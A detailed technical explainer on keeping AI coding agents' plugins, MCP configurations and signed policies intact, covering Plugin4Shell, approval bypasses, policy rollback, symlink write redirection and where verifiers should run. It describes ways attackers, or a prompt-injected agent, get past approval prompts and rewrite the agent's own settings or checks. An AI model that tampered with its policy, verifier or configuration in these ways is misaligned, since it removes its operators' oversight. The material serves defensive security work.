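AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, which Or Nevo, Dor Granat and Niv Hoffman published on September 17, 2026, describes how commit pinning failed in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. All four asked Git for the pinned commit but did not verify which commit they received. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could make Git deliver different code while the pin looked intact. The plugin then ran with the user's rights, giving the attacker remote code execution (RCE).

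In the first three agents, Git could interpret the pinned hash as the name of a branch, and the repository's owner decides what a branch contains. Gemini CLI had a separate weakness in the way it fetched commits. IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* identifies the step missing from all of them, a final look at the commit that is actually active:

```
checkout(pinned_commit)
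if active_commit() ≠ pinned_commit: stop
```

The flaw also affected plugins that users had already installed, because Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, and each update repeated the same unverified step. The attacker needed control of the plugin's repository, but AIR had found that this was realistic. It had earlier identified 925 skills in use whose maintainers had lost, or could lose, control of the repositories, affecting 134,000 agents.

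Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reports that AIR found the flaw in May and informed the vendors in June. Anthropic fixed it in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0. Google had deprecated Gemini CLI and did not plan a fix. Copilot had no fix when the report appeared. According to IlSoftware.it, GitHub responded that its platform rejects branch names that imitate commit hashes. The researchers replied that Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts.

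AIR argues that a marketplace cannot fully solve the problem, because the agent resolves the pin on the user's computer. AIR has a commercial interest because it offers its own marketplace, but the argument is sound. A signature on the marketplace's list of plugins would have stayed valid because the hash in the list was correct, so the agent has to check the files that arrive.

### Approvals that outlast what the user approved

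When a user approves a project folder, the gap between check and use can last for months. *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (Kev Breen, Immersive Labs, 2026) describes a maintainer who trusts their own project in Claude Code and later switches to a contributor's branch to review it. The branch contains an .mcp.json file, which lists MCP servers and the commands that start them. Claude Code ran the contributor's command as soon as it started, before the maintainer had typed anything.

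Anthropic replied that this was "working as designed". As in its answer to TrustFall, it holds that trusting a folder covers everything in the project, including branches the user checks out later. A malicious change to a trusted repository is outside the trust prompt's threat model. Anthropic added that VS Code's Workspace Trust works the same way.

Breen accepts that the model works this way but thinks it is wrong, because trusting a repository is different from trusting every branch anyone proposes for it.

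In *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, the security company Mindgard kept the name of an approved server but changed the command behind it. Claude Code ran the new command the next time it started, without asking for approval again. Codex and Gemini CLI also loaded changed configurations without a new approval. Mindgard reported this to all three vendors in February 2026, and none accepted it as a vulnerability.

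Anthropic told Mindgard that users should rely on pull requests and code review to catch such changes. That works for changes someone reviews before they reach the user's machine, but it does not help the maintainer Breen describes, who had opened Claude Code to do the review.

The comparison with VS Code is also incomplete. According to Mindgard, VS Code asks the user about the folder and asks them to confirm an MCP server again when its configuration changes. Cursor once tied approval to a server's name alone, and released a fix 13 days after researchers disclosed the flaw in 2025.

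Anthropic's documentation describes a separate approval prompt for a project's MCP servers. According to Anthropic, a freshly cloned repository cannot approve its own servers, because Claude Code ignores approvals in the project's shared settings until the user trusts the folder. Breen's and Mindgard's cases begin after the user has trusted the folder. Users should test whether their version asks again when the command of an approved server changes.

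Breen and Mindgard propose the same fix. When the user approves a project, the agent would store a digest of each configuration file that can run code. If any digest differs at a later start, the agent would ask for approval again. Mindgard would also have the agent store digests of the scripts these files refer to and show the user what changed and who changed it. Mindgard found that Codex already computes a fingerprint of the project's configuration but does not use it to withdraw trust.

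OpenAI objected that repeated prompts would lead to approval fatigue. Mindgard answered that these files rarely change, so most users would see no prompts in an ordinary week. That is plausible for a settled project, but Mindgard gives no measurements, and a team that often edits its tools would see more prompts. Signatures could reduce the number if the agent accepted changes signed by a listed colleague and asked only about the rest, but someone who stole a colleague's key could then make a bad change without triggering a prompt.

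Immersive Labs acknowledges that an attacker with local access could alter the stored digests too, and that some users would approve any change. The digests cover only local files. If a command downloads the latest version of a package each time it runs, the package can change while the command stays the same.

Administrators can already use Claude Code's managed settings to allow local servers by the command that starts them. Bughiu (2026), in *Fix*, explains that once an allowlist contains an entry for a command, entries that allow local servers by name stop working. A server whose command has changed then no longer matches and does not start. Claude Code drops it from the server list without a warning, so a user may spend a long time looking for a mistake in a valid file.

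### Repeating the check while the agent works

An agent that runs for weeks needs checks between restarts. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose one at the start of each task. An organisation registers every agent A with a digest h(A) of its definition, which includes its prompts and tools. Before a task begins, a central program called the Policy Engine hashes the current definition and applies this rule:

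π(A) = 0 if H(current definition) = h(A), and 1 otherwise

Each rule returns the probability of a violation, and the Policy Engine combines the results of all n rules:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

If the definition has changed, one factor is zero and v is 1, whatever the other rules return. The Policy Engine can then reject the task. After a legitimate change, the organisation registers the agent again, which creates a new digest and retires the old one.

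The check takes little computation because it depends only on the definition and runs once per task. The design is conceptual, and Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments. They also leave self-modification unsolved. For example, an agent that can run code might write a small program that sends email directly, gaining a new ability without changing its registered definition.

OpenShell, the NVIDIA sandbox software that NemoClaw configures, checks programs instead of the agent's definition. Its network policy can set which programs may contact which hosts. For example, one preset lets only Git contact github.com. According to NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs*, OpenShell gets the program's path from the kernel, identifies the programs that started it, and computes a SHA-256 digest of each on first use. If someone replaces one of these programs while the sandbox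 is running, the digest no longer matches and OpenShell denies the request.

This is trust on first use, so it cannot detect a program that an attacker replaced before the program's first request. It is also less informative for interpreters such as Python, which have the same digest whatever script they run. A rule that allows Python to contact a host therefore allows every Python script to do so. If a rule names no programs, any program in the sandbox can reach the host.

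The time an integrity check takes depends mostly on file size. Hashing a short policy takes far less time than a single call to a language model, so an agent can do it before every task. Hashing several gigabytes of model weights can take seconds or longer, so there is reason to do it only at startup or after a change. Frequent checks also interrupt work when someone has edited a policy but not yet signed it.

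Repeated checks still miss a change that an attacker reverses in time. Suppose the verifier checks the policy every T seconds, and the attacker alters it at a random moment for a seconds, where a is less than T. The chance that a check falls within the change is:

P(detected) = a / T

If a check runs every hour, it has about a 0.14% chance of detecting a five-second change made at a random time. An attacker who knows the schedule can avoid the checks entirely. If the agent reloads its policy during those five seconds, it loads the altered rules, which can stay in memory after the file on disk is restored.

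The agent can reduce this problem by recording the digest of the policy it loads for each task in a log it cannot edit afterwards. Ana can compare those digests with the digests of the versions she signed to find any task that ran under a different policy. She should also look for changes the agent made during that task, such as a new hook, because restoring the policy does not undo them.

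## Old policies that still carry a valid seal

An attacker with an old signed policy does not need to exploit the check-to-use gap. Suppose Ana's policy was once at version 1 and allowed two hosts:

```json
{
  "version": 1,
  "network_allow": ["api.example.com", "files.example.net"],
  "write_deny": ["/home/ana/.credentials"]
}
```

Ana then learned that strangers could read files uploaded to files.example.net, so she removed that host and signed the result as version 2. Let m₁ be the text of version 1 and s₁ its signature. An attacker with level 2 access puts both back, and the verifier computes:

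Verify(pk, m₁, s₁) = valid

The agent can now send data to files.example.net again. The signature on m₁ is still valid, but it shows only that Ana approved m₁, not that m₁ is still her policy. An HMAC has the same limit.

Old copies are often easy to find. Backups contain them, and if the policy is in a Git repository, the project's history does too, usually with the seals. Owners tend to tighten a policy after discovering a problem, so an attacker may want the version from before the fix.

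### Rollback in LocalGPT

LocalGPT accepts a rollback if someone restores an old LocalGPT.md with its old manifest. The startup check treats the old policy as "valid" because the HMAC covers only the policy text, and the check does not compare that text with an earlier version, a date or a counter. Ana could write a version number into the policy text, where the HMAC would cover it, but LocalGPT would not compare it with anything.

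The list of threats in LocalGPT's source code includes an attacker who changes both the policy and the manifest, but not one who restores old copies of them. The documentation for version 0.3.0 does not mention policy versions either.

Restoring an old policy would remove fewer of Ana's restrictions than deleting the policy, but `localgpt md verify` reports the old policy as valid, whereas it would report a deleted one as missing.

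LocalGPT's audit log could help detect rollback, because each entry has a field for the policy's digest. At startup, LocalGPT could compare the current policy's digest with the one in the latest "signed" entry. But the log can be rolled back too, because removing the newest lines leaves the remaining chain of digests intact. The function that checks the chain also reports no problem if the whole log is missing.

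### A version number and a stored counter

The usual remedy is for the verifier to store the highest version number it has accepted, V, and compare it with the sealed number in the policy, v:

accept if the seal is valid and v ≥ V, then set V = v

The verifier has to accept a policy whose number equals V, because the agent loads the same policy at every startup. But if Ana signed two different drafts as version 2, an attacker could swap one for the other. The verifier can prevent this by storing the accepted policy's digest with V and refusing any other text with the same number. It must also check the seal before it raises V. Otherwise, an unsigned policy numbered 1,000,000 would raise V so high that the verifier would reject all of Ana's real policies.

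The protection depends on where the verifier stores V. Here V is in a file next to the policy:

| Situation | v in the policy | V in the counter file | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 2 | 2 | Accepted |
| The attacker restores the old policy and seal | 1 | 2 | Refused |
| The attacker also writes 1 in the counter file | 1 | 1 | Accepted |

Anyone who can write the policy and its seal can probably write a third file in the same folder, so this counter adds no protection. Sealing the counter file doesn't help either, because the attacker can restore the sealed copy from when V was 1. Deleting the counter file also defeats the check if the verifier treats a missing counter as a new installation.

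V therefore has to be somewhere the attacker cannot write, such as a file owned by another user account, a different computer or a security chip whose counter can only increase. A new machine has no V yet, so Ana should set it herself when she installs the agent.

### Expiry dates, fresh values and revocation lists

If the sealed policy includes an expiry date, the verifier needs no record of earlier versions, but it needs a correct clock. If Ana signs each policy for 30 days and replaces version 1 after 10, the attacker can still use version 1 for another 20 days. A shorter period reduces that exposure but makes her sign more often. Setting the verifier's clock back makes an expired policy valid again. The verifier could detect this by storing the latest time it has seen, but that value would need the same protection as V.

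A server can confirm that a policy is current. The verifier sends it a random value r, and the server signs r together with h, the digest of Ana's current policy:

a = Sign(sk_server, (r, h))

The verifier accepts the policy on disk only if the signature is valid, r is the value it just sent, and the policy's digest is h. An attacker cannot reuse an old answer because it contains a different r.

Claude Code uses a simpler method for organisations that manage its settings centrally. According to Anthropic's *Server-managed settings*, it fetches the settings at startup and then every hour, with a request header that tells proxies not to return an old copy. If the fetch fails, it normally uses the last settings it saved to a file in the user's home folder. An attacker who can block the connection can therefore delay a stricter policy. With the setting `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh`, Claude Code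 exits if it cannot get fresh settings.

A revocation list names keys or digests that the verifier must no longer accept. Revoking a key invalidates everything signed with it, including the current policy, so Ana has to sign that policy again with a new key. Revoking digests is more precise, but she has to list every old policy that could do harm. A counter excludes them all with one number. An attacker can also replace the list with an older copy that lacks the newest entries, so the list needs its own version number or expiry date.

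| Remedy | What the verifier must remember | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Version number | The highest number accepted | Where the attacker cannot write |
| Expiry date | Nothing about earlier policies, but it needs the correct time | A clock the attacker cannot set |
| Fresh value from a server | r until the answer arrives, and the server's public key | r in memory, the key with the other trust anchors |
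| Revocation list | The newest list, or its version number | Where the attacker cannot write |

### Apple's LocalPolicy

On Macs with Apple silicon, each installed copy of macOS has a signed security policy file called LocalPolicy, which the hardware protects against replay. The policy controls how strictly the Mac checks software at startup. Apple lists its fields, which include a hash that identifies the installed system, the rules for third-party kernel extensions, and the settings for System Integrity Protection, which protects system files even from administrators.

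The Secure Enclave, a separate processor inside Apple's chip, signs the file. Apple's *LocalPolicy signing-key creation and management* explains why the Mac trusts that signature. The Secure Enclave creates the private key, called the Owner Identity Key, when macOS is first installed. An Apple server certifies the matching public key, and the Secure Enclave attaches the certificate to every LocalPolicy it signs. LLB, an early startup program, has built-in trust in the server's root certificate, which is the trust anchor. The key's certificate also requires each policy to contain the Mac's chip identifier, so one Mac cannot sign a policy for another.

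Suppose the owner turns off System Integrity Protection to test a driver and later turns it back on. Turning it off requires holding down the power button to enter a recovery system, which malware in macOS cannot do. But malware might have saved the permissive LocalPolicy and could try to put it back.

The Mac prevents this with a nonce, a value that it replaces when the policy changes. The nonce is in the Secure Storage Component, which the Secure Enclave can access but the main processor can't read. Each LocalPolicy contains a hash of the nonce:

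lpnh = SHA-384(nonce)

When the owner changes a security setting, the process is:

1. A new nonce replaces the old one in the Secure Storage Component.
2. The Secure Enclave signs the changed policy with the new lpnh.
3. It also signs the policies of any other systems on the Mac again, because they share the nonce.
4. At the next startup, the Mac accepts only a policy whose lpnh matches the stored nonce.

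The saved policy still has a correct signature, but its lpnh no longer matches. Even an attacker who controls the whole disk could not make it match without putting a value with the old hash into the Secure Storage Component.

During a software update, however, two nonces are valid at once so that the Mac can return to the old system if the update fails. The recovery system has its own nonce. If the owner locks a lost Mac through Find My, the Mac can stop its installed systems from starting by removing their nonces, and still start the recovery system. The owner can then reactivate the installed systems with an iCloud password. For some system files that Apple updates separately, LocalPolicy uses a counter instead of a nonce.

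The nonce works well here because the Secure Enclave signs the policy and can also access the nonce. A version number is easier for Ana because she signs on her laptop, and using a nonce would require her to get the hash of her server's current nonce before each signature.

LocalGPT also signs and verifies on one machine, and its users can get a similar effect by replacing the key. If Ana deletes the device key before signing a new policy, LocalGPT creates a new key, so HMACs made with the old one no longer match. This protects her as long as the attacker can reach only the workspace.

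### The Update Framework and withheld updates

The verifier cannot use a counter to detect a new policy that never arrived. If Ana's server gets its policy by download and an attacker blocks version 2, V stays at 1 and version 1 continues to pass. The attacker does this without changing any file on the server.

The Update Framework's *Security* calls this an indefinite freeze attack. The Update Framework, or TUF, is a specification for secure software updates. It grew out of work by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers. The Update Framework assumes that the attacker can control the answers to a client's download requests, for example by taking over a mirror, a server that holds copies of the files. It divides the signing among four roles:

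- Root lists the keys for all the roles.
- Targets lists the digests of the files that clients may install.
- Snapshot lists the current version of each targets file, so an attacker cannot combine files from different releases.
- Timestamp contains the digest of the current snapshot file, and an automated process signs it again at short intervals.

Each signed file has a version number and an expiry date. The client rejects a file as a possible rollback if its version number is lower than that of the last file it accepted, and as a possible freeze if it has expired. An attacker can still block an update, but cannot hide this after the last timestamp file expires.

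The timestamp key has to be on a machine that is always online, so it is easier to steal than the others. A thief could not use it to approve a new file, but could keep clients on an old snapshot until that snapshot expired. Ana could divide her signing in the same way. She would sign the policy on her laptop with a signature valid for a year, and a small server would sign the policy's version number and digest every day.

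To revoke a key, the holders of the root keys sign a new root file that leaves it out. When the root keys change, enough holders of the old keys and enough holders of the new keys must sign. The new file's version number must be exactly one higher than the last, so a client that has been offline has to go through each root file it missed, in order.

TUF also covers an attacker who steals a signing key and publishes a file with a huge version number, so that clients reject every later genuine update as a rollback. After the owners replace the timestamp or snapshot keys, clients delete their stored timestamp and snapshot files, which lets them accept lower version numbers again. Ana's verifier would need a similar way to reset V that the agent cannot use.

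TUF clients keep their record of accepted versions in files on disk. That is reasonable against a network attacker, but an attacker who can write to those files can roll them back along with the policy. The expiry dates then limit how long the old version works.

Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* describes these regular signatures as by far the most controversial part of TUF, because they address a fairly narrow threat. A daily signing service is probably excessive for a policy that changes twice a year and that Ana copies to one server herself. She can check the server to confirm that version 2 arrived. The service makes more sense for a company with hundreds of agents that download their policies.

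### Restores, offline machines and emergencies

Replay protection cannot distinguish an attacker's rollback from the owner's, which can be disruptive on systems such as Windows. In 2024, Microsoft addressed a flaw that let an attacker with administrator rights replace updated system files with older, vulnerable ones. Microsoft's *Guidance for blocking rollback of Virtualization-based Security (VBS) related security updates* (2024) describes a signed revocation policy that blocks the old files by version because there were too many to list.

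Once an administrator installs this policy, Windows locks it to the computer through two variables in the firmware, the software that starts the machine. One variable holds the policy's version number, and the other holds information about who may sign updates. If someone removes the policy or replaces it with an older version, the computer does not start and shows no error message.

The same happens when someone innocently restores a machine to a system without the policy. Uninstalling updates, using a restore point or even reformatting the disk does not remove the lock, and old recovery drives may stop working. To remove it, the administrator has to turn off Secure Boot, the firmware's check on startup software, delete the policy, and turn Secure Boot on again.

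Microsoft also provides a milder protection, on by default, that blocks old files only during the current session. The computer still starts if the user uninstalls the update. On some newer versions of Windows, users can roll back one update without losing access to protected keys, but only if the stricter policy is not installed.

If Ana restores an old policy from a backup but V is stored elsewhere, the verifier rejects the policy, and she has to copy the current version from her laptop. If she restores an image of the whole machine, V reverts too, and the verifier accepts the old policy without a warning. After restoring a whole image, she should check the policy's version before starting the agent.

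A counter works offline, but a server check needs a network connection, and an expiry date eventually stops an offline agent. An organisation can allow some delay by accepting a recent server answer for a limited time. Anthropic can require Claude Code to have an organisation's settings before it starts a session, but a recent saved copy is enough. The longer the permitted delay, the longer an attacker can keep an old policy in use by blocking the connection.

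Sometimes the owner urgently needs to return to an older policy, for example because version 8 blocks a host that the agent needs and work has stopped. Ana should copy the rules from version 7 into a new file, number it 9 and sign it. The verifier accepts version 9 without an exception to its rule, and version 8 becomes obsolete. Ana needs her signing key to do this, so a team that runs agents overnight should have a second person who can sign. Signing an emergency policy in advance is riskier, because an attacker who finds it can install it whenever its number is high enough. If the team keeps such a policy, its rules should be stricter than those of the normal policy.

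## Keeping the files, keys and verifier out of the attacker's reach

All the defences so far depend on the verifier being the program Ana installed and having the right public key. An attacker at level 4 can change the verifier or the key, or make the server run a different program instead.

An attacker can exploit launch settings, which are easy to overlook. When a script starts a program by name, the system searches the folders listed in the PATH environment variable and runs the first match. If an agent can write to a folder early in the list, it can put its own program there under the verifier's name. According to NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Best Practices*, NemoClaw limits PATH to system folders at startup for this reason. Bernstein's environment variable for accepting unsigned servers is another launch setting that an attacker could use.

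Ana could write a second program that checks the verifier's digest before starting it, but the attacker could then change the second program, and a third would have the same problem. The chain of checks has to start with something the attacker cannot change.

### Secure boot and measured boot

Computers can end the regress in hardware. When a computer powers on, it first runs a small program, b₀, that ordinary software cannot alter. b₀ starts the next program, and so on through the firmware and the boot loader to the operating system's kernel.

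Under secure boot, each program checks a signature on the next one:

bᵢ runs bᵢ₊₁ only if Verify(pkᵢ, bᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁) = valid

If an attacker alters the kernel on disk, its signature check fails and the boot loader does not run it. If the attacker also removes that check from the boot loader, the boot loader's own signature check fails. Apple's LLB runs early in such a chain.

Measured boot records what ran without stopping anything. Before each program starts the next, it hashes it and adds the digest to a register R in a security chip such as a TPM:

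Rᵢ₊₁ = H(Rᵢ ‖ H(bᵢ₊₁))

Software can extend this register but cannot set it to a chosen value, so the final value depends on every program in the chain and their order. An altered boot loader could record a false digest for the kernel, but the firmware has already recorded the altered boot loader's own digest. In attestation, the chip signs the final value together with a random number from another computer, which then compares the signed value with the one it expects.

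Secure boot works without outside help, whereas measured boot protects Ana only if another machine examines the result and acts on it. Omega, a research system for running agents in the cloud, combines the two. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, designed it for customers who do not trust the cloud operator. It runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the operator cannot read it. The startup sequence is:

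1. The processor's security hardware measures a small program, the trusted monitor, before the virtual machine starts.
2. The monitor loads the firmware, and the firmware loads the kernel.
3. Omega hashes both as they load and records the digests in a virtual TPM.
4. It compares the digests with reference values stored in the monitor and continues only if they match.
5. On request, it gives the user the measurements and a report signed by the hardware.

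These measurements describe each program as it was when it loaded, so the digests stay the same if an attacker later exploits a bug in the kernel. Bodea and colleagues exclude such compromises from their threat model, along with physical attacks on the hardware.

On an ordinary server, secure boot usually checks nothing beyond the kernel and its drivers. Ana's verifier starts later, as a normal program, so a machine can pass every boot check and still run an altered verifier. To protect the verifier too, she could include it in a signed, read-only system image or have the kernel check the signatures of the programs it runs.

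### Blocking writes to configuration files

An agent that cannot write to its policy, the verifier or the launch settings has far fewer ways to attack them. In January 2026, NVIDIA's AI Red Team published *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, which lists three mandatory controls: limit network connections to known destinations, block writes outside the agent's project folder, and block the agent's writes to configuration files anywhere.

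The third control applies even inside the project folder, where the agent can otherwise write freely. Configuration files there can define hooks and MCP servers, which often run outside the sandbox, as the hooks did in CVE-2026-25725.

The Red Team would not let the user approve such a write either. Because of approval fatigue, it requires the user to edit the file directly. This is stricter than Embrace The Red's advice to have a human approve each edit, and it would rule out Seal's permission prompts. It is also somewhat less convenient. Ana can still ask the agent to draft a new hook, but she has to copy it into the file herself, and she could copy a malicious one.

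The Red Team, like LocalGPT's developers, wants the operating system to enforce such limits because attackers can use a permitted tool to reach a forbidden one. NVIDIA's NemoClaw, for example, sets its Landlock file rules when it creates the sandbox, and the operator must recreate the sandbox to change them.

Blocking direct writes is not enough if the agent can ask a more privileged program to write for it. OpenClaw's agents can change settings through a tool called `gateway`. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), the tool refused changes to settings on a hand-maintained list, but the list did not keep up as OpenClaw gained new settings. A prompt-injected model could change settings for running commands, forwarding credentials, network security and the operator's own policy controls, and the changes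 survived a restart.

OpenClaw fixed the flaw, GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr, in version 2026.4.23 by reversing the list. With S for all settings, D for the old list of protected settings and A for the new list of permitted ones, the agent can change:

before: S \ D

after: A

OpenClaw's old list named the settings an agent could not change, so the agent could change any new setting that developers forgot to add. The new list names the settings an agent can change, so a forgotten setting stays blocked. It contains only a few settings for prompts and models, and for when the agent responds to mentions of its name. NemoClaw's proposed merging code blocked only the gateway settings, so it had the same weakness as OpenClaw's old list.

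Only the owner's agent could use the `gateway` tool, but OpenClaw's developers still rated the flaw as high severity because they treat the language model as untrusted in their security design, even when it acts for the owner.

A seal would have helped here only if the gateway could not make one. A gateway that resealed its configuration after every change would have sealed the malicious settings too. If Ana had signed the configuration on her laptop, the next startup check would have caught those settings.

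### Links that redirect a write

A rule or approval prompt that names a file can fail if that name resolves to a different file. In July 2026, Wiz's *GhostApproval* described this problem in six coding assistants. A hostile project contained a symbolic link that looked like an ordinary settings file but pointed to a sensitive file outside the project. When the assistant edited the apparent settings file, it changed the sensitive one.

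The assistants differed in what they showed the user and when.

| Assistant | What failed | Status on July 8, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | It wrote first, then offered to undo the change | Fixed |
| Cursor | The user approved the link's name, not the real destination | Fixed |
| Google Antigravity | The user approved the link's name, not the real destination | Fixed |
| Windsurf | It wrote before the accept and reject buttons appeared | Report acknowledged, no fix |
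| Augment | It wrote without asking | Report acknowledged, no fix |
| Claude Code | The prompt named only the link | Anthropic disputed the flaw; newer versions show a warning |

In one of Wiz's tests, the link led to Claude Code's own settings file. This appeared in the model's reasoning, but the prompt still named a harmless-looking project file. An attacker could point such a link at a policy or the verifier's stored key.

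Anthropic replied that the case was outside its threat model because the user had trusted the folder and then approved the edit. Wiz argued that consent means little if the prompt names the wrong file. Wiz has the better argument, because Anthropic's reply relies on the user's approval of the edit, and the user approved a change to a different file from the one Claude Code changed.

The two companies also disagree about when Claude Code began showing a link warning. Anthropic said it added one in version 2.1.32 on February 5, nine days before Wiz's report. In its summary, Wiz lists a later release, version 2.1.42, for Claude Code and dates the warning to version 2.1.173. The first warning may not have covered Wiz's case, but neither company explains the difference.

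The Hacker News found no sign that anyone had used the technique in a real attack. It also reported that Adversa AI published a similar finding, SymJack, in May, covering six agents including GitHub Copilot and Grok Build. Two teams found the same mistake in many products, so a shared design habit is a more likely cause than unrelated errors.

Wiz advises tool makers to find a link's real destination before asking the user to approve a write, warn if it is outside the project, and write nothing until the user approves. The assistant should also open the destination once and write through that handle, so that an attacker can't redirect the write by changing the link after approval. Kernel rules are less exposed to this attack because the kernel follows the link before deciding whether to allow the write.

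Hard links are more difficult to handle because they give one file two equal names, so there is no separate destination to find. According to an August 2026 preview of NVIDIA's *Understand Filesystem Controls*, NemoClaw's "shields up" lock replaced each protected file with a fresh copy that the agent's account could not write to. Any existing hard link still led to the old file, as did any handle that a program had opened for writing before the lock. Replacing the file therefore also solves the check-to-use problem of programs that keep writing after a file becomes read-only.

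### Where the verifier runs

How easily an attacker can reach level 4 depends largely on where the verifier runs.

| Location | What an attacker needs to disable the verifier | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own process | Control of the agent | One bug can defeat both |
| Another process, same user | Any unrestricted program running as that user | The separation stops accidents more than attacks |
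| Another user's process | Administrator rights, or a flaw in the verifier | Someone has to manage accounts and file ownership |
| The kernel | Control of the kernel or of what starts with it | Installation needs administrator rights, and a mistake can affect the whole machine |
| A confidential virtual machine, outside the agent | A flaw in its trusted software or the hardware | It needs special processors and more setup |

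NemoClaw has used both of the middle arrangements. In the "direct" one, a supervisor runs as the administrator, OpenClaw's gateway runs under a second account, and the agent runs under a third. In the one OpenShell manages, all three run under the agent's account. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Base for Lifecycle Control* acknowledges that the OpenShell arrangement creates no user-level isolation and provides no proof of where a process came from if the agent is malicious.

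If the gateway and the agent share an account, the agent can stop the gateway and restart it with an altered configuration, as NVIDIA warned in May 2026. The sharing results partly from another security control, a kernel flag that OpenShell sets to stop processes in the sandbox from gaining privileges. The flag also stops NemoClaw's startup program from switching the gateway to its own account. In August, NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Base for Lifecycle and Shields Control* described a plan to retire the shared-account arrangement once OpenShell could run the supervisor as the administrator or give the gateway a separate account. The November version still includes that arrangement.

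Running the gateway under a separate account protects its process, but not necessarily its configuration. NVIDIA's page still covered the Shields lock in August. By November, NVIDIA had removed that coverage and no longer promised that an agent's configuration would stay unchanged after setup. Operators who relied on the lock should check whether their version still has it.

The November page also lists what NemoClaw trusts: the operator, NemoClaw's command-line program on the host, OpenShell's control software, the container runtime and the fixed contents of the container image. It does not trust the agent, anything the agent can write, environment variables that can change, or replies from the network. An attacker with administrator rights on the host is out of scope, because they already control the sandbox. Such a list helps anyone deciding where to put a verifier, because a level 4 attacker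 could target any trusted item.

### SeaBee's signed updates in the kernel

SeaBee, a Linux security tool from the US National Security Agency (NSA), is designed to protect its policies even from administrators. It enforces them with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel. Its update rules would suit an AI agent's policy, though SeaBee is not specific to agents.

As NSA's *Cryptography in SeaBee* explains, the first version of a policy needs a signature from a key that SeaBee already accepts. An update needs a higher version number and a signature from the same key as the original. If Ana signed a policy, a colleague could not replace it, even if SeaBee also accepts the colleague's key. SeaBee saves accepted policies and keys in folders it protects, and it verifies the policies again after a reboot.

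SeaBee loads a root public key at startup as its trust anchor and prevents anyone from changing it while SeaBee is running. Turning SeaBee off requires a request signed with the matching private key. An administrator's password alone is therefore not enough to replace the key while the system is running. Someone who starts the machine from another disk could still replace the key, so SeaBee also needs secure boot or disk encryption.

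By default, any administrator can add a new signing key. A stricter setting, `verify-keys`, accepts only new keys that the root key has signed. NSA considers the default no less secure, since a new key cannot change policies that another key signed. But `verify-keys` would be the better choice for Ana if her agent loaded every policy SeaBee accepted, because an attacker could otherwise add a key and use it to sign their own policy.

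NSA advises owners to encrypt private keys and keep them off the machines SeaBee protects, preferably on a separate secure system or in a hardware security module (a dedicated device for storing and using keys).

An attacker who finds an old signed shutdown request on the disk can reuse it to turn SeaBee off. NSA tells owners to delete these requests after use, but backups may still hold copies, as with old policies. A request that included a random value from the running SeaBee process would work only once.

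### Omega's policy check and what it costs

Omega puts the policy check outside the agent but inside the same confidential virtual machine. It uses the processor's privilege levels to separate three groups of programs. The trusted monitor has the most privilege, the software that manages agents and enforces policy comes next, and the agents and language models have the least. An agent cannot see or change the policy check, and it cannot contact a tool or another agent directly. It sends a request to the policy engine, which forwards it only if the policy allows.

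Bodea and colleagues measured 39.8 milliseconds for one policy check, which added less than 2.5% to a language model request of about 1.67 seconds. With the whole Omega system, each turn of an agent's work took 7% longer on average than with ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than with containers, neither of which used the graphics processor's confidential mode. Omega was 5% to 20% faster than a setup that gave every agent its own confidential virtual machine.

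These figures come from a prototype that did not yet use the privilege levels or trusted boot, the parts that would protect the policy engine from a compromised agent. The researchers estimated that switching between levels would add at most 0.03%, based on a separate measurement of about 0.01 milliseconds per round trip. That estimate is plausible, but the tests do not show that the isolation works. The timings also leave out attestation, which took 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent, although Omega can reuse most of those results.

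Bodea and colleagues also tested the policies against five kinds of attack in which planted text led the model to misuse its tools. The attacks succeeded in 90% to 100% of attempts without policies and in none with them, though stopping one kind depended on the user refusing a confirmation request. The researchers wrote the policies for attacks they already knew, so a policy for everyday use would probably do less well.

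One model made the correct tool call in 99% of normal cases, 71.2% after an attacker had planted text, and 81% when Omega also enforced its policy. After Omega blocked an attack, the model sometimes recovered, but often it still did not do what the user had asked.

### Records kept outside the machine

If an attacker reaches level 4 despite these measures, checks on the same machine may report nothing, but evidence stored elsewhere can still reveal the change. NemoClaw's August design included a simple version of this safeguard. When an operator locked the configuration, NemoClaw saved SHA-256 digests of the locked files on the host, outside the sandbox. If someone with administrator rights in the sandbox rewrote a file and then restored its read-only permissions, the file no longer matched its saved digest. A sandbox locked before NVIDIA added this feature had no saved digest, and NVIDIA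 advised rebuilding such a sandbox before trusting a new digest, since the files might already have changed.

Logs need similar protection. signet, a proxy that checks an application's requests to a language model, keeps an audit log in which each HMAC also covers the one before it. In outline:

tᵢ = HMAC(k, entryᵢ ‖ tᵢ₋₁)

Unlike LocalGPT's log, signet's log uses a secret key, so an attacker who can only write to the file cannot recalculate the chain. But signet stores the key on the same machine. signet's *Security policy* describes the log as tamper-evident, not tamper-proof, because someone with both the key and write access can rewrite the entire chain.

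signet's answer is an external timestamp under the internet standard RFC 3161. The proxy sends a digest of tᵢ to a timestamp authority, an independent service that signs the digest together with the current time:

rᵢ = Sign(sk_TSA, (H(tᵢ), time))

Suppose Ana's verifier logs the digest of every policy it loads. On March 3 it loads an altered policy, and on March 10 the attacker rewrites that entry and recalculates all the later HMACs. The chain is valid again, but the new value for March 3 needs a new timestamp, which the timestamp authority will date March 10. Ana can detect the change by comparing the two dates on another computer, using a copy of the authority's public key that the attacker could not replace.

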